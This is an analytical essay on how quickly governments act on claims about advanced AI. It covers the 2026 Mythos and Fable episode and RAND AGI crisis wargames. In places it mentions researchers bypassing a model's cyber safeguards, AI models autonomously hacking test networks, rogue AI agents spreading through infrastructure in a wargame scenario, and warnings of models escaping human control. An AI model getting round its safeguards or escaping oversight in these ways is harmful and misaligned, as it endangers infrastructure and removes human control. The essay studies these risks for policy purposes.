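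Aschenbrenner expects officials to believe late and then all at once. He says hardly anyone took COVID seriously in late February 2020, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of national income. The odds calculation also gives a pattern of late, sudden belief. His other precedent is the Uranium Committee, which he says wasted at least a year, by Szilard's reckoning, and ignored the British report for months. His account leaves out the state of the physics, which caused much of the delay. If AI is similar, the date of an AGI project depends at least as much on what the models can do as on when officials are convinced.

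A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, went further in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), asking for nationalisation plans in case AGI threatened the constitutional order.

About 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) records wide scepticism among them about a Manhattan Project for AI. The original project depended on secrecy and on a government that dominated the work, whereas companies do most AI research, across many countries and partly in the open. Participants preferred "no-regrets" actions that would be useful whatever happened to AGI, such as war games, independent testing and a hub for agencies to share information. They found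 existing efforts fragmented and aimed mostly at current systems. The government still lacked robust plans for what to do if future systems went badly wrong.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the meeting, so the guests may have been more worried than typical officials. They still disagreed about timing, and some thought AGI was too distant or too vague an idea to deserve sustained attention.

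### Slow, or properly cautious?

The argument that officials were slow is based on the number of warnings they heard. The Capitol meeting came 842 days after the extinction statement, longer than Roosevelt needed after Einstein's letter, and the participants were still asking for contingency plans. Beall partly blames the people who understood AI. Many of them had thought it dangerous to discuss AGI in Washington because officials might join the race, and he thinks this left many in the capital unaware of AGI or inclined to dismiss it.

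The dates from 2023 suggest that governments acted on AI fairly quickly. Britain funded its taskforce before the extinction statement, and the American executive order came 153 days after it. By comparison, the Uranium Committee of 1939 took 111 days to transfer $6,000.

The opposing case is that the evidence was weak and came from companies that profited when people believed it. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers still saw the laboratories' claims as marketing in March 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that even the warnings helped the companies. In a September 2023 speech, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's language and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Months later, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI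 Act.

If a chief executive would sign such a statement whether or not he believed it, his signature is almost no evidence that it is true, and 350 signatures count for far less than 350 independent reports. The academics' signatures deserved more weight. Hinton, for example, had recently abandoned his estimate that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away.

An official who finds the evidence weak but the stakes high should seek better evidence. Britain did so in 2023 by hiring people to test the models, and the Biden administration did so with its reporting duty, at little cost to the government. Caution is therefore a good defence of what both governments did up to January 2025, but not of ending the duty, which cut off some of the information a cautious official would want. The Trump administration may have had other reasons for ending it, such as the burden on companies.

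The evidence had also improved by 2025. Within a few years, models had outscored human experts on several widely used tests, and anyone could check this without trusting a chief executive. The scores helped to show that the technology was real, but they were weak evidence of whether it would be decisive, and the participants at the Capitol thought benchmarks poorly suited to measuring strategic risk. Officials therefore had good reason not to start a Manhattan Project for AI in 2025, but much less reason to put off war games and contingency plans, which cost little.

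### Where the 1939 comparison breaks down

The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in 2023 that people needed to have the conversations "that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". In both cases, scientists warned of a technology nobody had yet built, and a rival power made the warning urgent. One difference was access to leaders. Sachs did not get to see Roosevelt about Einstein's letter until 70 days after it was written, while the heads of four AI companies met the vice president five months after ChatGPT came out.

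They were also talking about products on public sale. Sunak or Biden could try a chatbot, whereas a minister in 1939 had no small atomic bomb to inspect. This made it easy to believe that AI was real, but perhaps harder to believe that it was dangerous, because current products made silly mistakes and the warnings were about their successors.

Einstein's claim was about one device, and within two years the MAUD Committee could tell ministers what it would weigh, what it would cost and when it could be ready, with arithmetic that a critic could check. At the Capitol in 2025, one speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that would leave governments in a permanent fog, and a third as a system that speeds up AI research. Each of these capabilities would need different evidence and give a government a different reason to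 act. They could also arrive years apart, so no single test could settle the question as the Daventry test did for radar.

Governments also had less influence over whether AI was built than over whether the bomb was. Without Roosevelt there would have been no American bomb in 1945, but the AI laboratories raised their own money and kept working through the order, the memorandum and the reversal. Buchanan worries more about how governments use AI. He points out that the British and French invented the tank, but the Germans worked out how to use it.

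## Claude Mythos, Fable and the US government, April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April 2026. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about it. In 2023, the government had taken 153 days after the extinction statement to impose a duty to report. This time the warning was immediate, but the agencies that gave it waited weeks or months to use the model themselves, and the White House was divided for much of the year over what to do.

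### The warning to the banks

Bessent and Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the meeting at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of them were already in Washington for a lobby group's meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come. On the Friday, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that there was "definitely a sense of urgency" and that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release. The Bank of Canada met its country's major banks about Mythos that day, and the Bank of England was planning a meeting of its own.

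Mythos Preview could find software flaws that the developers did not know about and write code to exploit them. Anthropic described three cases that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. None of these cases concerned banks directly, but *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money, and that this helped to alarm the Treasury secretary.

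Counting from the announcement makes officials look faster than they were, because Anthropic had been discussing the model with the government beforehand. A week after the announcement, its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that it had briefed the administration, saying that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026)). Some partner companies had already used the model for several weeks. If officials first heard of it at about the same time as those companies, they took weeks to act, which is still very fast. One reason may be that bank regulators, like the Air Ministry in 1935, were already working on the problem. They had for years made banks hold capital against losses from cyberattacks, so they already understood why a model that was better at hacking would matter.

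Semafor reported that within a week the Treasury was asking for access so it could look for weaknesses itself. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, which called the meeting "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)).

These officials wanted help from a company that the Pentagon was trying to exclude from its own work. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to take its models out of military work. In the week of the bank meeting, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the label. But the National Security Agency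 (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks codes and protects government networks, kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

### The order dropped in May and signed in June

The administration debated for months whether to respond with an executive order, and President Trump planned to sign one in front of technology executives on Thursday 21 May. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it off while some of them were still travelling to Washington. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March but still advised him. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".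 A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a term for people who expect AI to end in disaster.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that Mitchell (2026) described as narrower in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Under the plan Axios had seen in May, companies might have shared a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days. Participation seems to have been voluntary in both versions. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article, says the May draft would have forced new systems through government checks, but Axios, which had reported on the draft itself, called the testing programme voluntary at the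 time.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a scheme for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models counted. Developers could ask whether a model qualified, lend it to the government, and help choose the trusted partners who would get it early. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on the scheme authorised mandatory licensing or approval before release.

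Half of the order concerned using the models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had 30 days to issue directives and to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry would divide the work of finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Someone quoted in Insurance Journal asked what the government planned to do with a model it received 30 days early. The question was fair because the order gave no details of safety tests, although classified tests would not have appeared in a public text.

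### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way around the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Bessent what the researchers had found.

Accounts differ on how Amazon came to raise the problem with the administration. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up during a pre-scheduled call with White House officials on another subject. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, describes Amazon as responding to the administration's request for feedback. A request would mean officials were checking the new model within two days of its release, rather than learning of the problem because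 an executive happened to be on the phone. Both accounts rely on unnamed people who knew Amazon's side, and no public evidence settles which is right.

On Friday morning Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, met to decide on a response, with Bessent joining from the road. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called him to say that a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Because the letter barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the underlying model, Mythos 5, for everyone. When Amodei called back to say that this would be the effect, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

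Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and acted only when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier sign that officials saw a threat to national security. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts could both be true, because Amodei could have refused within the 90 minutes.

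For about a day, the government's case seems to have rested largely on a single report from Amazon. Amazon had money in Anthropic and stood to lose if the warning hurt the company, so its word deserved more weight than a rival's. But Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every laboratory's best models. Security experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, and Anthropic said that rival models on public sale could do what Amazon had shown. If they were right, Amazon would have been almost as likely to get its result from another leading model, so the report should not have done much to convince officials that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

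An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach Mythos's level of skill, so a similar hole in their safeguards exposed less. That is a coherent reason for treating one company differently. The official also said that any future model crossing the threshold would have to go through the government before release, which is hard to reconcile with what Trump had signed ten days before.

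A US official said the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention, but did not say whether that was before or after the letter. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company had to make more. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the situation a fragile truce.

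The letter did harm, though the people who sent it had expected almost none. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). That week the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks and cyber defence. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any laboratory would now volunteer a model for testing. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can switch off any infrastructure they control, and a British MP, Al Carns, pointed out that hospitals had been using Fable 5. Officials had probably set C, the cost of acting on a false or overstated claim, too low in the formula for the action threshold.

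### How long each step took

| Date | Step | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve warn the banks | 0 |
| 14 April | Treasury reported to be seeking access | 7 |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the first order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the second order | 56 |
| About 10 June | CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview | About 64 |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
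| 7 July | CISA reported to be scanning government code | 91 |
| 15 July | Federal Reserve still asking for access | 99 and counting |
| August | Officials finalise the testing framework | 116 to 146 |
| 10 September | Framework still unpublished | 156 |

Friedman's division of lags fits these dates well. The recognition lag was close to zero, but the lag between recognition and action lasted months, and the government restricted the models faster than it used them. About a day after Jassy's call, it issued an order that removed two models from the market. It took about nine weeks from the April warning to give its own cyberdefence agency full access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

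CISA had been among the agencies that Anthropic talked to in April. On 10 June Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported that technology chiefs across the government had no clear direction on how to get the model or what to do with it. The next day Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, described officials considering whether the agency should scan federal networks. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, it already had full access at about that time, but still no guidance. Four weeks later it was searching government code for bugs, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, reported from unnamed sources. (iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code*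 (2026) had the same story, apparently from the Reuters news agency, so the two reports may well count as one.)

For a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival, as in the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, 91 days is half the lead. Anthropic had limited the release so that the owners of important software could use that time to fix it before others built a similar model, which Anthropic expected to happen soon.

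The Federal Reserve did worse than CISA, although it had helped raise the alarm and runs some of the payment systems that banks were worried about. On 15 July its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, reports that roughly 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, had the model in April and that Anthropic added more than 150 in June. At least one bank that the Federal Reserve had warned could therefore search its own systems with Mythos for three months while the Federal Reserve could not. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks of all sizes were concerned about access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.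 Whether the Federal Reserve got the model later is not public.

Nobody has explained this gap. Disbelief can't be the reason, because the Federal Reserve was convinced on the first day. Anthropic chose the first users, the White House gave agencies no instructions, and the Pentagon's label probably made some officials nervous about signing anything with the company. The Federal Reserve had waited 99 days for a product that already existed and that it could easily afford, whereas the Uranium Committee only half believed the physicists it kept waiting for $6,000.

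### Officials who disagreed

"The government believed" describes these events only loosely. Bessent came closest to being a sponsor in the sense used here. He raised the alarm about Mythos early, worked with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic, and helped get the order signed. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury was involved, since CISA and the standards agency NIST usually deal with security flaws. The reason may be that Bessent was convinced and Trump listened to him. Lindemann's title in 1941 also did not make him an obvious person to decide on a bomb.

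Sacks had just as much access and argued for the opposite. His argument got stronger in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat the leading American ones on some tests. He wrote that the rest of the world would not follow American rules, and that this was "how you lose the AI race".

One source told Axios that during the June dispute the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical fault would normally require. OpenAI was in daily technical discussions over its next model, GPT-5.6, which it was holding back. Yet according to Raw Story's summary, the New York Times found in September that no single official coordinated AI policy. The national security adviser, Marco Rubio, rarely took part, the White House no longer had the post that covered cyber and emerging technology under Biden, and several staff who worked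 on AI security had left. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Chris Fall, had resigned in July, three months after the administration picked him.

The president called concerns about AI safety a "HOAX". Insiders told the Times that he feared a pause in AI investment could bring down the wider economy. He also rejected Amodei's proposal that the industry slow down and admit outside inspectors. But after a summer of unexpected failures, some officials who had once favoured leaving the industry alone were privately taking AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons more seriously.

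Trump's remark is poor evidence that he doubted AI was powerful. He probably would not have dropped an order so as to protect the country's lead in AI if he had thought it was a fad, and according to the official who spoke to Axios, he was behind the export controls. He and Bessent both treated the technology as real and important, which is all that the definition of recognition lag requires. They seem to have disagreed over whether the danger or the delay would do more harm, and more evidence about what the models could do would not have settled that. Better evidence could deepen the disagreement, because releasing a more capable model is more dangerous and holding it back also does more harm.

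Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August, roughly on the June order's schedule. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it, so outsiders could not see what the government had agreed to do when a model crossed the threshold. Companies can comply with an unpublished threshold if officials have shown it to them, but legislators, allies and smaller developers can't challenge it before the next emergency.

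### Was it hype?

The suspicion that Anthropic's claims served its commercial interests deserves serious consideration. Sacks had for some time accused the company of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. By June it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, and a reputation for building the world's most formidable model probably helped. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks* pointed out that the official alarm in April rested on Anthropic's own materials. More than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic said it had found were still unfixed, so it could not safely publish them.

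Anthropic did what it could to let outsiders check its claims. The maintainers of the software could confirm the flaws that they had fixed. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and see that the text has not changed since April. If only half of the company's claims were true, the chance that 30 randomly chosen flaws would all be genuine would be about one in a billion. Anthropic chose its own examples, so they were not a random sample, but the hashes make it harder for the company to hide claims that turn out to be false.

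Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence of how far its warnings could be trusted. It held the model back from paying customers and promised up to $100 million in free use to organisations fixing their software. Giving up revenue made its warnings seem more credible, though a cynic would answer that scarcity is good marketing. The cynic could also point to the June dispute, in which Anthropic, having warned of a leap in hacking skill, argued that what Amazon's method drew out of Fable 5 was widely available elsewhere. An official who heard both positions within ten weeks might understandably have been irritated, but they are compatible, because a narrow bypass may release only a little of what a model can do.

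Others exaggerated too. In June a claim spread that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi of The Economist, whose post had helped to start the claim, said he had quoted Senator Mark Warner accurately but that the quote had lost its context as people shared it. An official who saw the claim and then the correction would have had reason to discount the next alarm.

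The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from testers who do not sell the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs simulated company networks for models to attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168. The models' hacking ability was therefore real, and Anthropic had been right that other companies' models would soon have it.

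The same tests had limits that support some of the sceptics' doubts. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A bank with staff watching its systems is a harder target. The results show that the models can hack, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an attack would bring down a payment system, which Bessent had feared. By December, the main claim that someone could still reasonably call hype was that these skills would be decisive.

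### The cryptography results of late November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by one of its internal Claude models. Lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and finding particular points in them seems to be hard even for a quantum computer. The United States therefore chose lattice methods for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its new standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. These standards are to replace systems that a large quantum computer could break. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gave a new attack, a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers hope for.

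Officials could accept the claim immediately because a computer had checked the proofs step by step in the proof language Lean. The truth of the result therefore did not depend on whether the company profited from it. The MAUD Committee, by contrast, had spent fifteen months checking Frisch and Peierls's memorandum.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, considered the consequences in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The assessment came out on the same day as the papers, so the panel had presumably seen the work in advance. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, expected it to improve, and advised everyone to carry on moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST, which wrote the standards, announced in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*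 (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident. This official judgement came three days after publication, faster than anything else in this account, probably because the panel could compare a precise theorem with a precise standard.

In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that they were reacting to other, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography that people use now, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed these were separate from Anthropic's papers. The American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

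Outsiders can't see the evidence, so they can only ask how likely officials would be to say this if the discoveries were minor. Officials might well say it anyway, since governments had been urging people to switch for years and urging them again takes little effort. The call to switch still looks right if the threshold for acting is low. But it puts organisations in an awkward position, because they have to hurry from old systems with an undisclosed weakness to new ones whose mathematical family has just been somewhat weakened.

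### London and Beijing

Also on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

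This goes further than Sunak's reply to the extinction statement in 2023, and the committee at least gives one person the job of combining what departments know, a job nobody had in Washington. But the commitments require little of the government. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

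In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life.

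It is hard to say how much an essay in Qiushi reveals about what Xi Jinping and his colleagues believe. China trails the United States in computing power and might encourage talk of catastrophe to get its rival to slow down. But Qiushi is written largely for the Party's own officials, an odd audience for a bluff aimed at Washington. At the least, Chinese officials who read the next report of a model misbehaving will already have seen the idea in a journal the Party uses to tell its members what to take seriously.

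## Exercises in which officials must judge a claim of advanced AI

The public record of 2026 shows when officials acted on claims about AI but little of the debate behind their decisions, because they met in private. RAND has tried to observe such debates by simulating crises. In its Day After AGI games, participants play the president's top security advisers and respond to an emergency involving advanced AI while notetakers record the discussion.

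RAND published the first results of its "Day After" games in October 2025. Around then, Rich Girven, who works on the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and more than 1,400 player hours. The number of runs is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### How a game works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of RAND's games. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a game with many groups. In most of the security scenarios, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players defend their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who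 has run it.

Each game has two turns and is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions, and the group then debates options from its imaginary staff and settles on a recommendation to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first-turn recommendation, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

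This method predates concern about AGI. RAND used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. In that study, senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry played through a conflict with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

The notetakers record the judgements behind the players' decisions and the government capabilities and written plans the players wished for. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect the United States to make policy on AGI mostly in response to particular incidents, since nobody can predict what form its effects will take. If they are right, some leaders will first have to decide during an emergency whether they believe in AGI, with little time to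 check.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the game that bears most directly on recognition. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. Mitre had put a similar case to senators in March 2025.

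Players recognised that they had to judge whether both claims were true, and neither is easy to check. A Chinese programme would show that Beijing believed AGI was a year away, but Beijing could be wrong. A foreign spy would have seen just as much determination in Perón's construction on Huemul Island. The American company is better placed to know what it has built, but it wants help, so it has a reason to call an impressive model AGI.

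The players wanted the government to be able to make these judgements itself. Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to the six runs. According to Predd and colleagues, players also wanted officials to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would consist of. Testing could go a long way towards providing the verification. Government scientists could, for instance, give the model unpublished problems on computers that the company does not control. No test of the model alone could answer the questions about advantage, because the answers depend on how fast others catch up and what the owner does in the meantime.

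An example with invented numbers shows how much the second judgement matters. Suppose the players initially put the chance that the company has AGI at 10 percent. They think a company with AGI would be three times as likely to make such an announcement as one without it, so they raise their estimate to 25 percent. The model then passes a government test with a likelihood ratio of 20, and they raise it to 87 percent. One player thinks real AGI would have a 40 percent chance of giving a decisive advantage, and another thinks 90 percent. They therefore put the chance that the company has decisive AGI at 35 and 78 percent respectively.

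In the actual games, players' views of the first-mover advantage influenced their recommendations. Those who expected a strong advantage more seriously considered options that might help American developers but risked destabilising relations with China. They favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

How long players thought they had to act depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two definitions that suggest why. Under one, AGI is a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. A government might have months or years to respond to that, because companies and armies would need time to put it to work. The other emphasises a system's ability to reach superhuman levels quickly, which could leave a government with weeks. A leader thinking of the second definition will resent a three-month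 review that a colleague thinking of the first may find quick. More evidence about the system won't settle their disagreement unless it shows how fast the system is improving.

Even the scenario's 12 months would be short by the standards of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt ordered urgent research 86 days after the MAUD report, which was quick for a claim of that size, but the same delay would use almost a quarter of that time.

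The players spent much of their time on what to do before they were sure the claim was true. They debated what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also considered giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Sharing secrets requires more certainty than building power stations, because officials can't take secrets back once shared, while new power stations would be useful even if the company had exaggerated. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

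In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two RAND researchers argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will dominate its rivals, would itself endanger the United States. They prefer to deter conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient, an idea they take from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. For an official using the threshold formula, C, the cost of acting on a false claim, should therefore include China's reaction to seeing the United States start to race.

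### When the event is obvious and the cause is not

Players in Robot Insurgency have no reason to doubt that a cyberattack has happened. It has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, but the intelligence agencies cannot say who did it. A week later in the story, they confirm that autonomous AI agents were responsible and are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking control of factories.

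In all four runs, which RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted the United States to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China.

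Officials must judge how sure they need to be before acting, as well as whether a claim is true. If wrongly mobilising against China would be four times as bad as wrongly holding back, they should mobilise only if they are at least 80 percent sure of Chinese guilt. A group that is 60 percent sure should therefore wait, even though it considers China by far the most likely culprit. But the players also feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive responses. This may be reasonable, since waiting does more harm if another attack is coming, but it lowers the threshold for mobilising without making anyone more certain who was to blame.

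Players looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Wohlstetter had recommended much the same approach to ambiguous warnings.

They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, capture copies of it, and trace it to its owner. Many pointed out that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies, so the government might have to depend on the AI laboratories. If the suspected model belonged to one of those laboratories, the laboratory's engineers would know the most about it but would also have the most to lose.

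In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, starting a pandemic, and states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". The players knew that AI had helped to make the virus, but one outbreak couldn't show how many more groups could now make one, so they still had to judge whether the technology was decisive. An official who thinks AI speeds up competent biologists will watch the groups already under suspicion, while one who thinks it lets amateurs do the work has reason to restrict the models.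 The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in either case.

Believing quickly in a new technology does little to help leaders who have no means of responding to it. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draw on 26 games about the economic and social effects of AGI, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm safety nets. Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has.

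### Arguing over whether it is a crisis

The clearest sign of lost time comes from Europe, where Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one game each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each game, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded a frontier model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody could download and run, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

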